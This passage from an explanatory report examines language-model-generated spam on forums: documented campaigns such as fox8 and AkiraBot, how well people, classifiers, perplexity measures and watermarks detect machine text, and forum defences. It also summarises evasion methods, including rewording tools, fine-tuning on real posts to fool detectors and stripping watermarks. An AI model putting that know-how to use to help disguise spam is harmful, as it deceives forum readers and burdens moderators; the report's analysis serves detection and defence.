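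Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 posts that revealed the use of a language model, 81% of them refusals to write something harmful. These made up roughly 1% of the network's output, given an average of about 150 posts per account. The fox8 operator seems to have worked without the human editor that Brown and colleagues expected such a bot to need, and the revealing posts led researchers to the whole group. Yang and Menczer note that a simple filter for the stock phrase would have prevented this discovery.

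### AkiraBot

AkiraBot is the best-documented commercial case. It sent advertisements for search-ranking services through the contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web With SEO Spam* reports that the service was a scam costing about $30 a month, and that the bot also filled comment sections.

SentinelOne's report *AkiraBot* is based on copies of the spam bot's files and logs. The bot copied text from the target's website and passed it to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with an outline of the sales pitch. The resulting message mentioned what the business did, so it looked individually written. The same brand had spammed websites in 2023 with wording from a file of templates. The operator thus switched from templates to a language model, a change forum users had been worrying about since 2020.

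Much of AkiraBot's programming went into evading spam defenses. It disguised its automated browser as an ordinary one, down to the installed fonts and the time zone. It used three commercial services to get past CAPTCHAs and sent its traffic through a network of proxies. It also kept changing the web address in its messages, but SentinelOne still considers those addresses the easiest thing to block, now that the wording is always different.

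The logs list more than 420,000 targeted websites. A log from January 2025 records over 80,000 successful submissions, while the failure logs from that time list only 11,000 sites. A submission counted as successful if the form went through, whether or not anyone read the message.

AkiraBot's oldest files date from September 2024, so it ran for at least four months before OpenAI acted on SentinelOne's findings and disabled its access. Its record allows a rough check of Musser's calculation, in which monitoring matters only if the developer detects at least one in 1,000 misused drafts. If AkiraBot needed one draft for each of its 80,000 successes, a detection rate of 0.1% would have led to about 80 bans, but the program's many versions contain only two access keys. OpenAI's actual detection rate for this kind of request must have been tiny, probably because asking for a polite marketing message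 about a small business looks normal.

### Applications and influence campaigns

AkiraBot relied on volume, but generated text can also cause trouble for a very small community. In 2025, Kyle Kingsbury complained about machine-written applications to join a Mastodon server with a few hundred members. An applicant has no posting history, no network of friends and often no link to check, so the moderator has only the text to judge. Kingsbury's account is one moderator's experience and doesn't measure what the applicants gained, but it describes a case where the defences that worked elsewhere are missing.

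In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names, but the operation's generated comments on social media also appeared to draw little attention. OpenAI's 2022 retrospective included a count of abusers but no information on what their text achieved, so even this vague statement about results is an improvement.

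### What gave the operators away

| Case | First clue for outsiders | Measured response |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid comments | 897 submissions from one address | None, as Weiss withdrew them |
| Porr's blog | Writing style, to a few readers | 26,000 visitors, 60 subscribers |
| thegentlemetre | Speed and length of replies | Hundreds of upvotes on some comments |
| 4chan bots | Constant posts under one country's flag | Replies from regulars |
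| Zurich accounts | Unknown signals in Reddit's filters | 137 deltas |
| fox8 | Leaked refusals | Unknown |
| AkiraBot | The program's own files and web addresses | 80,000 submissions, sales unknown |

Behaviour gave the first clue in the Medicaid, AskReddit and 4chan cases, and probably for most of the Zurich accounts. Wording gave the first clue only for Porr's blog and fox8, and even there the style was rarely conclusive. The decisive evidence was text the operator had failed to delete, such as a refusal or an app's label, which a program can remove automatically. Kingsbury's applications are the exception, because a moderator has only the style to judge.

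For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers at Stanford posted fact-checks under YouTube videos from an account openly labeled as an AI. YouTube removed many of the first comments, and the researchers suspected that either the links or the AI label had triggered the spam filter. Later comments got through. Some received no replies, one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis, and other comments led to lively debate.

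### Whether anyone made money

None of these cases includes a figure for income, so there is almost no evidence of the value per surviving post, the most important term in the profit equation. They record votes, visits and changes of opinion instead. An advertiser needs readers to buy something, which is harder than getting them to award a delta. Awarding a delta is free, and the Zurich accounts still won only one for every 13 comments.

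AkiraBot may have needed few customers to cover its costs. If solving a CAPTCHA and generating the text each cost a tenth of a cent for each of its 420,000 targets, the total would be $840, excluding proxies and the programmer's time. Covering that would take 28 customers paying $30 each for one month, or one customer for every 2,900 successful submissions. Storm's pharmacy made one sale for every three million e-mails that reached a mail server, so AkiraBot would have had to persuade about a thousand times as large a share of its recipients. A message about the recipient's own business may well be that much more persuasive.

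The operator kept improving the program through many versions, which suggests that it was making money or that the operator expected it to. The reviews on Trustpilot, a site for rating companies, don't show whether it did. SentinelOne suspects the operator of generating some of the five-star reviews, and the occasional one-star reviewer complains of a scam or spam.

### The campaigns nobody found

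A sample of exposed campaigns contains too many careless operators. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" for this reason, and their figures hint at how much of the network itself they may have missed. They found the accounts by searching for the stock phrase, so an account that never leaked it is not in their data. The 1,140 accounts had 1,205 revealing posts between them, barely more than one each. If leaks happened at random, with an average of m per account, then the average among accounts with at least one leak would be

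m / (1 − e^(−m)).

Setting this equal to 1,205/1,140, or about 1.06, gives m ≈ 0.11. Only about 11% of accounts would then have leaked anything, out of a full network of around 10,000. These estimates are very rough, since some accounts may have been more prone to leaks than others and the operator may have deleted some of them. But it is hard to explain why so many accounts leaked exactly once unless others never leaked.

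The Zurich experiment gives a more direct indication. Its operators posted for four months, and nobody outside Reddit would have known about the 13 accounts that survived if the operators had not written to the moderators. Stunts have the opposite bias, towards successes. Porr had a reason to publicise a blog that reached the top of Hacker News, while anyone whose generated blog found no readers had no such reason.

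Researchers can also look for generated comments in general, not only those exposed by an operator's mistake. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, to 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. After ChatGPT's release, machine-written comments did not accumulate faster in communities where people seek information than in the others. By one detector's estimate, they fell by 5.7% in the information-seeking communities relative to the others.

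This is evidence against the idea that generated answers have swamped Reddit's advice forums in particular. It is much weaker evidence about spam, because the comparison would miss a rise that affected both groups equally. The detector behind the 5.7% figure also reliably recognised only GPT-4o's comments. A small campaign can still matter to its operator, and the Zurich accounts' entire output over four months would make up less than 1% of a sample that size.

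## Detecting machine-written comments from the text

Account behaviour exposed many of the operators caught so far, but the moderator of a small board often has only the wording of a comment to judge by, which may be a few dozen words long. Some people and programs are good at recognising machine-written articles, but comments that short are much harder to recognise.

### What readers notice

In the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tested whether people could tell machine-written news articles from real ones. They took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com and had GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of it write an article of about 200 words for each. Around 80 Americans per model took a quiz that mixed these articles with the real ones, rating each on a scale from very likely human to very likely machine. The accuracy figures leave out "I don't know" answers,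 so guessing gives 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers also ran the quiz with a deliberately bad model.

| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (full GPT-3) | 52% |

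The 95% confidence interval for readers' accuracy with the full GPT-3 runs from 49% to 54%, so they may have been guessing. Accuracy was again 52% with longer articles of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters stories. Nobody hand-picked GPT-3's articles, which makes this result stronger than Weiss's similar one with selected Medicaid comments.

Most readers have probably not improved much since. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. A warning can help a lot, but forum users rarely get one. In one study, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who did not know.

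Experience writing with language models also helps people detect machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them machine-written. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 57% of the generated articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, and they were nearly as confident as the other five. Those five, who often wrote with language models, caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. They went on to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once. They looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says" where models use synonyms.

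A forum can't afford to hire such a panel. Each reader earned $2 per article, so a verdict from all five costs $10. A spammer can get about 200,000 comments from GPT-6 Luna for the same amount. A moderator who uses language models a lot may have the same skill, but one reader is less reliable than five. One of the five experts caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when Russell and colleagues had o1-pro disguise its style.

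Social media posts, which Russell and colleagues did not test, offer far fewer clues. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 250 people tried to tell GPT-4o's tweets from human ones and were right 61% of the time. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 real tweets, most of these differences disappeared and readers' accuracy fell to 54%.

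### Trained classifiers

Text detectors are meant to do the same job automatically. One common type is a classifier. Its developers collect texts by people and by language models, label them, and adjust the program until its scores separate the two groups. They then set a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it as machine-written. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged, but lets more machine text through.

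Solaiman and colleagues built several classifiers to detect text written by GPT-2. A simple one, which used only the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. A more accurate one was based on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It was about 95% accurate on 510-token texts from the largest GPT-2. Texts had to be around 70 English words long before its accuracy passed 90%, and many forum comments are shorter than that.

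The classifiers' accuracy also depended on generation settings that a spammer can change in seconds. A model can pick each token (a word or part of a word) from its whole vocabulary or from only the most likely candidates. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on text for which GPT-2 had chosen among its 40 most likely tokens. The detector was about 99% accurate on similar text, but only about 50% accurate, no better than chance, when the same GPT-2 model chose from its whole vocabulary. Developers who knew about this problem could largely fix it by training the detector on text generated with a more varied method of picking tokens.

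A classifier also goes out of date as new models appear. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text on human writing and text from newer models. At the midpoint threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human-written passages as machine-written. OpenAI built another detector for newer models but withdrew it in 2023 because it could not reliably distinguish machine-written text from human writing, according to *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026).

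Commercial classifiers have improved a lot since then, partly through better training examples. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes how the company Pangram trains its detector on human texts, each paired with a machine-written text on the same subject and in the same format, so that the detector has to learn differences in style. Pangram also looks for human texts that its detector mistakes for machine-written ones and trains on those, which it credits for its low false positive rate.

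### Perplexity and related measures

Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, on the theory that a model tends to write words that models find likely. The usual measure is perplexity. If a text has N words, and the model gives each word a probability p after reading the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

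Suppose a model gives the four words of "Thanks for the tip" the probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. If the last word is instead "gravy", with a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16. Lower perplexity suggests that a machine, rather than a person, wrote the comment.

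Replacing one word with an unusual one can raise the perplexity of a 40-word comment from 4 to about 4.6, while the same change in a 400-word article would raise it to less than 4.1. A short comment's score therefore depends heavily on a few words, which a spammer or an editing program can easily change. Plain perplexity also measures how predictable a text is, which is a poor guide to whether a machine wrote it. People often write predictable comments such as "Thanks, that worked for me", and a technical question full of part numbers has high perplexity whoever wrote it.

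Fast-DetectGPT, a newer method, corrects for this by asking how surprising the words are compared with what the model would expect at that point in the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* gives its formula, which in simplified notation is

score = (Σ log p − Σ E[log p]) / √(Σ Var[log p]).

The first sum covers the words actually in the text. E and Var are the average and variance of log p if the model itself had picked the word at each position, so a higher score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Length matters because, if every word adds the same small amount of evidence, the numerator grows in proportion to N and the denominator only in proportion to √N. The gap between typical human and machine scores therefore grows with √N, and is less than a third as large for a 40-word comment as for a 400-word article.

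On Reddit, Fast-DetectGPT worked well for posts and badly for comments. The researchers had four language models write posts and replies, then measured how well detection scores separated these from human ones. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for posts was between 0.875 and 0.966. For comments, it was 0.794 with GPT-4o and between 0.552 and 0.664 with the other three models. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, did better on comments, with 0.939 for GPT-4o and 0.850 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.698 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four.

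Even these figures exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers did not score texts under 200 characters. In 2024–25, this cutoff excluded about 56% of comments in the informational communities and 73% in the hobby communities.

Detection methods based on word probabilities work best when the detector can use the model that wrote the text. A moderator seldom knows which model that was, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their main models for outsiders to run. Detectors therefore substitute an open-weight model, which may assign different probabilities to the same words.

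### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by building a statistical pattern, or watermark, into it. In one well-known design, before the model picks each token, it uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In text written by a person who doesn't know the key, about 50% of the tokens will be green.

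If the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 70%, a 400-token article would contain about 280 green tokens instead of 200, far too many to be a coincidence. A 40-token comment would contain about 28 instead of 20. Around 0.8% of human comments of that length would have at least 28 by chance, and a detector with its threshold at 28 would still miss about four in ten watermarked comments.

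Editing weakens the pattern, since each replaced word may turn a green token red, and having another model reword the comment can remove it altogether. A larger obstacle, as Russell and colleagues point out, is that watermarking depends on the model's developer, unlike the other methods. The developer has to add the watermark and give moderators a way to check for it. A spammer can avoid it by running an open-weight model without the step that favours green tokens. A watermark would mostly catch spammers who use a commercial chatbot out of convenience, although the fox8 network and AkiraBot suggest there are quite a few of them.

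### How well current detectors do

Companies that sell detectors advertise nearly perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98% accuracy for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests on longer texts come close to these figures. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that a model had written from a simple request. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version of Pangram caught 96.7% of fully machine-written documents with no false positives.

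A detector that makes no mistakes on 495 human texts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram and GPTZero in 200 human texts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. On a forum with 10,000 comments a day, that would mean up to 150 wrongly flagged comments daily.

The best independent evidence on how commercial detectors handle short texts comes from Jabarian and Imas, who analyzed passages of under 50 words separately. Their Amazon reviews are also close to what a covert marketer would post. The machine-written reviews came from four models, so the table gives misses as a range.

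| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | Machine-written reviews missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| GPTZero | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 | 29.5% | 13.4–41.8% |

Pangram's result is impressive for so little text, but there were only about 160 human passages under 50 words across all genres, so one or two texts can shift these rates noticeably. In their main test, Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold separately for every genre, using the value that worked best on that set of texts. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. A moderator has to choose a threshold without knowing which comments are machine-written. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short passages.

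Companies and researchers who use detectors on real sites tend to avoid short comments. In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack added a tool that lets readers scan posts with the detector Pangram (McPhee 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). The tool also scans comments, but only those longer than 100 words, according to Substack's announcement, quoted by Racket News. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, restricted its analysis to comments that averaged 387 tokens, partly because detectors are more reliable on longer texts. Those comments were, on average, almost ten times as long as the posts in Musser's cost estimates.

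### Rewording and imitation

Most tests use text that nobody has tried to disguise. Jabarian and Imas also ran their machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a commercial program that rewrites text to make it look human-written. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the passages in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21% of the shorter texts. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones.

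Imitating a particular writer also helps machine-written text evade detectors. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these pieces, compared with 1% or less for simple requests. For blog posts, the genre closest to forum comments, Pangram missed 4%, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. A spammer can get examples by copying comments from the target forum.

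Text from fine-tuned models is even harder to detect. When plain GPT-4o wrote tweets from a description of the topic, GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of a set that was half human-written and half machine-written. After Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to about 50%. Fine-tuning any of the models they used cost at most $26 and took no more than three hours. Even a classifier trained on the fine-tuned GPT-4o's own output reached only 72%. Classifiers trained on the output of similar fine-tuned models generally did worse, and a spammer has no reason to share the exact model. Dawkins and colleagues did not test Pangram, so the best current detectors may do better, but this is the strongest evidence that a careful spammer can get short comments past a detector.

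People also edit machine text for innocent reasons, and use models to correct text they wrote themselves. Some detectors have a "mixed" category for such text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as machine-written, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. A moderator who flags every comment with a suspicious label will therefore have a false positive rate well above the advertised one.

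### Several comments from one account

A detector that is unreliable on a single comment can be quite reliable across 20 comments from the same account. Suppose it flags 2% of human comments but only 30% of a spammer's machine-written ones, because the spammer has disguised them. If a moderator investigates every account with at least three flags among 20 comments, and the detector's errors are independent, this rule will select about 96% of the spammer's accounts and only 0.7% of human ones. Solaiman and colleagues similarly argued in 2019 that if a detector almost never flags human text, flags on even 1% or 2% of an account's output are grounds for suspicion.

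Trokhymovych and colleagues tested detectors on posts from the fox8 network. They had trained the detectors on Reddit and Telegram messages, some written by real users and some by two open-weight models imitating them. On new messages of this kind, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.97, falling to 0.92 for messages under 50 characters. On individual fox8 posts, which came from a different model and platform, no detector scored above about 0.72. But when they averaged the scores across all of an account's posts, one detector reached 0.99. About 20 posts per account were enough for 0.97.

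The fox8 accounts were fairly easy to detect because they used an early version of ChatGPT and had posted its refusals, which exposed them. Averaging also can't remove an error that affects everything a person writes. For example, detectors can be biased against people writing in a second language, so one such person may be flagged repeatedly, and the 0.7% in the example would be too low. A spammer who uses each account for only one or two comments leaves too little text to average. Pooling is more useful against karma farming, which requires a long posting history.

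### What a moderator can infer from one flag

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the comments it flags if few comments are machine-written. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments and uses a detector that catches 90% of machine-written ones, with a false positive rate of 2%, close to Pangram's rate on very short reviews. If 200 or fewer of the comments are machine-written, the detector would be expected to flag more human-written comments than machine-written ones.

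| Machine-written comments | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The results differ because human comments, and therefore false alarms, outnumber machine-written comments by more as the latter become rarer. In general, if b is the share of comments that are machine-written, c the share of those that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

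share of flags that are right = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b)).

Lowering the false positive rate helps most. At 0.1%, 90% of the flags would be right on the forum where 1% of comments are machine-written. Detectors may reach that rate on long posts, but nobody has shown it convincingly for comments of a few dozen words.

A moderator usually knows more about a comment than how common machine-written comments are on the forum. This detector flags 90% of machine-written comments and 2% of human ones, so a flag makes the odds that a machine wrote the comment 45 times higher. If the account is new and the comment praises an obscure product, the moderator might put the chance at one in five before seeing the flag. The flag then raises it to 92%. For a comment by a longtime member, the chance might start at one in 1,000, and the flag raises it only to about 4%.

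The factor of 45 holds only for text similar to what the detector was tested on. At 50% accuracy on a balanced set, as with GPTZero on tweets from fine-tuned models, a detector flags human writing as often as machine writing. The factor is then 1, and the moderator learns nothing from either a flag or a clean result. A single flag on a short comment is a good reason to look at the account, but it is too weak to justify a ban or a public accusation. It also does not show that the comment is spam, since the writer may have used a model only for help with their English.

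## How forums detect and limit spam accounts

A moderator can ban a spam account without knowing who or what wrote its comments, based on the account's age, where its traffic comes from, how fast it posts and how other users react to it. Platforms seldom explain how they use this evidence, because spammers would adapt.

In 2021, Reddit accidentally exposed some of its spam filter's internal notes. lyra (2026), who moderated a few small Reddit forums at the time, describes the error in *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals*. When the filter removed a comment, lyra's app normally showed only the word "Auto", but for about an hour it showed the filter's notes instead. One note concerned a comment from an account that was about an hour and a half old.

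| Entry in the note | Value | Would better text change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam score of the text | 0.73 | Yes |
| Reports from users | 4 | Probably |
| Karma | −1 | Probably, over time |
| Account age | 0.06 days | No |
| Internet provider | Comcast Cable | No |
| "Hosted", probably meaning traffic from a data centre | False | No |
| E-mail provider | Gmail | No |
| Browser, language and connection details | Edge on Windows, US English | No |

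Only the first entry depends directly on the wording. The note doesn't show how much weight Reddit gave to each entry, and the company may have changed the system in the five years since. But the browser and connection details are similar to the signs that exposed XRumer in 2011, and they help explain why AkiraBot's operator worked hard to imitate an ordinary browser.

### Checks at sign-up

Reddit now looks for suspicious signals as soon as someone creates an account, according to a July 2026 announcement quoted by Social Media Today. A new account has no comments, karma or reports, so the company must be relying on things like the IP address, browser and e-mail provider, which a language model can't improve.

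Small forums have less information for identifying spam accounts. In *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, a 2024 thread on the support forum for the discussion software Discourse, one administrator traced a suspicious account to a VPN provider and wanted a warning whenever a new user connected through a VPN. VPNs hide a user's internet address, and many honest people use them for privacy, so a warning makes more sense than a ban.

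Fluent machine-generated text weakens sign-up checks that ask for writing, such as the Mastodon applications that Kyle Kingsbury screened. Kingsbury, quoted by Willison, suspected that an automated campaign was submitting applications to get accounts and post links to a market research company's reports. Honest applicants still have to write an explanation and wait for a decision, but their explanations no longer distinguish them from spammers.

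Two other people in the Discourse thread described simpler protections. One ran a private, invitation-only community. This still works, but it turns away strangers who might have become good members. The other thought the best defence was using a small and very difficult language, because it stops people who post spam by hand. A language model removes much of that protection, since the spammer no longer needs to know the language.

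### Limits on new accounts

Many forums let new accounts do less than old ones. A Discourse account starts at trust level 0 and gains permissions as its owner reads and takes part. These limits stop spammers who want to register, post a link and leave, but they also frustrate honest newcomers who joined to ask one urgent question.

One administrator in the thread described a quiet forum that had needed little upkeep for years until new accounts began posting replies with hidden links. The administrators raised the trust level required to start a topic, and generated replies then increased. These replies had no obvious links and did not answer the question, and the administrators concluded that bots were slowly building up a reputation. Accounts that had been unused since registration also became active. Akismet, a commercial comment filter used by many sites, did not stop the generated posts.

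Ten harmless posts are enough to unlock links on the forums that Shin and colleagues described. A spammer would pay $4.40 for them at Musser's average price for human writing, but only about a twentieth of a cent to generate them with GPT-6 Luna. Requiring a minimum number of posts therefore delays spammers but adds little to their expenses. A minimum account age is a better safeguard, though the dormant accounts suggest that some spammers register well in advance.

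Another administrator held each newcomer's first few posts for review and kept suspicious accounts at level 0 until they wrote something clearly on topic. The forum had a specific subject, so faked interest usually showed in the first post. But this check relies on a person judging the text, and the administrator soon reported in the same thread that it had missed an account posting with ChatGPT or a similar program.

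### Speed and reading time

That account stood out because its owner had hardly read anything. It had spent eight minutes on the site, all on the day it registered, and posted six comments. The administrator then searched the forum's database for accounts still at trust level 0 that had posted more than once and had less than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of reading time. The search found a few more, including some that the forum had already suspended.

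Better text doesn't help spam evade such a search, although a spammer could defeat it by leaving pages open for a while. The search also catches honest people who visit only to ask a question and answer a few follow-ups. The administrator proposed using signals like this to mark accounts for review, which seems right because a short visit is weak evidence by itself.

Speed also matters when many accounts post together, because moderators have to keep up with them. In February 2023 a network of accounts fed questions from r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum with two million members, to ChatGPT and posted the answers. Sarah Gilbert, one of the forum's moderators, told Vice that the team had no trouble recognising the text but found it difficult to deal with how quickly the answers arrived. At the height of the attack the moderators banned 75 accounts a day for three days. They never learned the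 attack's purpose, though a couple of the posts promoted a video game.

A limit on posting speed makes the spammer buy more accounts. An account that posts once a minute, as thegentlemetre did, can publish 1,000 comments in under 17 hours. If a forum allows each account ten comments a day, publishing 1,000 in one day takes 100 accounts. At the 9.3 cents that Novaknown found for a new Reddit account, these cost $9.30, while the text costs 5 cents. Few ordinary members would notice a limit of ten a day, but the most active ones, who often answer the most questions, would reach it.

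### Connections between accounts

Spreading comments over many accounts makes each account look more normal, but it also gives a platform more chances to connect them. The accounts may share internet addresses, browser details, registration dates or advertised links, or they may follow one another, as the fox8 accounts did.

Suppose a platform has an independent 1% chance of catching each account, and catching one exposes the whole network. A network of n accounts then escapes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten accounts, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. Each additional account puts all the others at risk, so the trade-off between volume and value works much as the optimists on LessWrong hoped. A language model removes shared wording as a way to link the accounts, but other connections remain, such as shared proxies and links. To limit this risk, an operator can divide the accounts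 into groups with separate proxies and links, but this costs more.

Volunteer moderators see much less of a spam campaign than the platform does. The network that attacked r/AskHistorians also posted on r/AskWomen, r/AskEconomics and r/AskPhilosophy, each of which has its own moderators. Moderators can check an account's public history for signs of a campaign, but Reddit has since let users hide that history. PPC Land (2026) reports that moderators saw bot farms using the option to avoid notice. Reddit's automated systems can still examine hidden histories. Withdrawing the option would hurt honest users who have good reasons to hide their histories, such as avoiding harassment.

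### Votes and karma

Fluent text helps a spammer most where readers' approval counts, as it does on forums with voting. Spammers can also gain from speed. Gilbert (2026) explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that an early comment on Reddit has longer to collect votes, which then make it more prominent. A language model can write an answer in seconds, while a historian may need hours to write a careful one.

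On r/AskHistorians, moderators rather than voters decide which answers stay up. They remove jokes, bare links, short replies and anything else that isn't a thorough answer. The rule makes room for experts, but it also excludes brief answers that are correct.

Karma is a weak guide for the same reason. A moderator of r/Cybersecurity told Vice in 2023 that the team had a good detection rate for ChatGPT text that openly served marketing. The moderator called the team's tools "frankly useless" against karma farming and had no idea what share of it they caught. The difference makes sense, because only an advertisement has to mention a product. The "good" rate for marketing is also an impression, because moderators can't count the convincing advertisements they took for ordinary recommendations.

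Platforms can look for fake votes much as they look for fake accounts, by examining who cast them. Reddit revokes nearly 2 million votes a day. Novaknown found that a purchased vote costs 2 cents, so a day's revoked votes would be worth about $40,000, although many probably came from operators' own accounts.

### Reports from users

Regular members know what a normal post on their forum looks like, and many of them read far more posts than the moderators can. The quiet Discourse forum asked its members to flag posts that looked generated, and its administrator found that this helped. On r/Cybersecurity, reports occasionally caught karma farmers that the moderators' tools had missed. The account in lyra's note received four reports in its first hour and a half.

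Reports work less well against fluent text because someone has to notice a problem first, and a bland but relevant comment gives members little reason to complain. Members also report people they dislike or disagree with, so a forum that removed comments automatically after a few reports would let any small group silence someone. It is safer to use reports to decide what a moderator reads next.

### Review by moderators

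Moderators can remove a generated comment for poor quality without proving that a machine wrote it. After ChatGPT appeared, r/AskHistorians got five to ten generated posts a day, then more, but the number had fallen again by the time of Vice's article. The moderators thought their strictness might explain the fall. Even when they did not remove a post for being machine-written, it usually broke the rules on depth and accuracy. A moderator of r/AskPhilosophy said that ChatGPT was very bad at philosophy and that its posts had become relatively uncommon there, but added that they might instead be getting harder to detect.

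These interviews are from early 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. Fewer generated answers are now shallow or false, so a rule against such answers catches fewer of them. The rule also doesn't help against invented personal recommendations.

Reviewing flagged posts and accounts takes moderators a lot of time. On the quiet Discourse forum, someone had to go through flagged posts every day, and two people had to check the difficult cases. r/AskHistorians banned 225 accounts during the three-day attack. If a moderator needed two minutes for each, the bans took seven and a half hours, while replacing the accounts would cost about $21 at Novaknown's prices.

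Volunteer moderators still do much of this work on Reddit. The Star reports that they were responsible for more than 52% of removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025. That figure also covers insults, repeated questions and off-topic posts, so their share of spam removals may be different. In 2023, a moderator who knew Reddit's wider systems told Vice that people were removing most ChatGPT accounts by hand because the automated systems struggled with them.

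Spammers can also become moderators, because anyone can start a forum on Reddit and moderate it. Shanzila Ahmed, who runs the agency that plants posts for chatbots to cite, told Bloomberg that creating forums on specialised topics had helped some customers get cited. No independent volunteer reviews the posts in these forums, so only Reddit can act against them. Ahmed acknowledged that the risk of suspension had increased.

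### Moderation by language models

Moderators can also use language models to read comments, as LessWrong users suggested in their debate about GPT-3. Reddit uses models to find coordinated behaviour and artificial enthusiasm that its older systems missed. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, expects model-assisted moderation to help Reddit bring in "the prospective great user" while getting better at keeping spammers out, according to remarks quoted by CX Today. This would address the main drawback of blunt limits, which treat honest newcomers the same as spammers.

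The fall in model prices has helped moderators as much as spammers. If a forum gets 10,000 comments a day and has GPT-6 Luna read each one with its context, 300 tokens in all, and answer in ten tokens, it pays about 35 cents a day. Including each account's last 20 comments, at 40 tokens apiece, raises the cost to $1.15 a day. A forum run by volunteers can afford that, though somebody still has to set up the system and check the model's decisions.

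Including an account's past comments in the check is worth the extra cost. A language model can't reliably tell a real recommendation from a paid one by a single short comment, and neither can a text detector or a person. With the account's history, the model can detect that a user who claims to have owned a vacuum cleaner for two years was asking which one to buy last week. A platform can also compare thousands of accounts. Fluent text is less of an obstacle to these checks because they rely on contradictions and coincidences rather than clumsy sentences.

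A spammer can also have a model check each draft against the account's earlier comments. This works best against small forums that use a standard model with standard instructions, because the spammer can guess both. Reddit's systems also have data that no outsider can see.

Reddit now acts on hateful and violent English text within five seconds of detecting it, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. The same speed would be useful against spam, since some planted posts reach chatbots within a day. But the five seconds don't include the time before detection, and a spam post may go undetected for weeks.

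### Reddit's figures for 2026

On 16 June 2026, Huffman posted figures on how much spam Reddit stops, covering blocked views and revoked votes. Reddit repeated these figures and added to them on 6 July.

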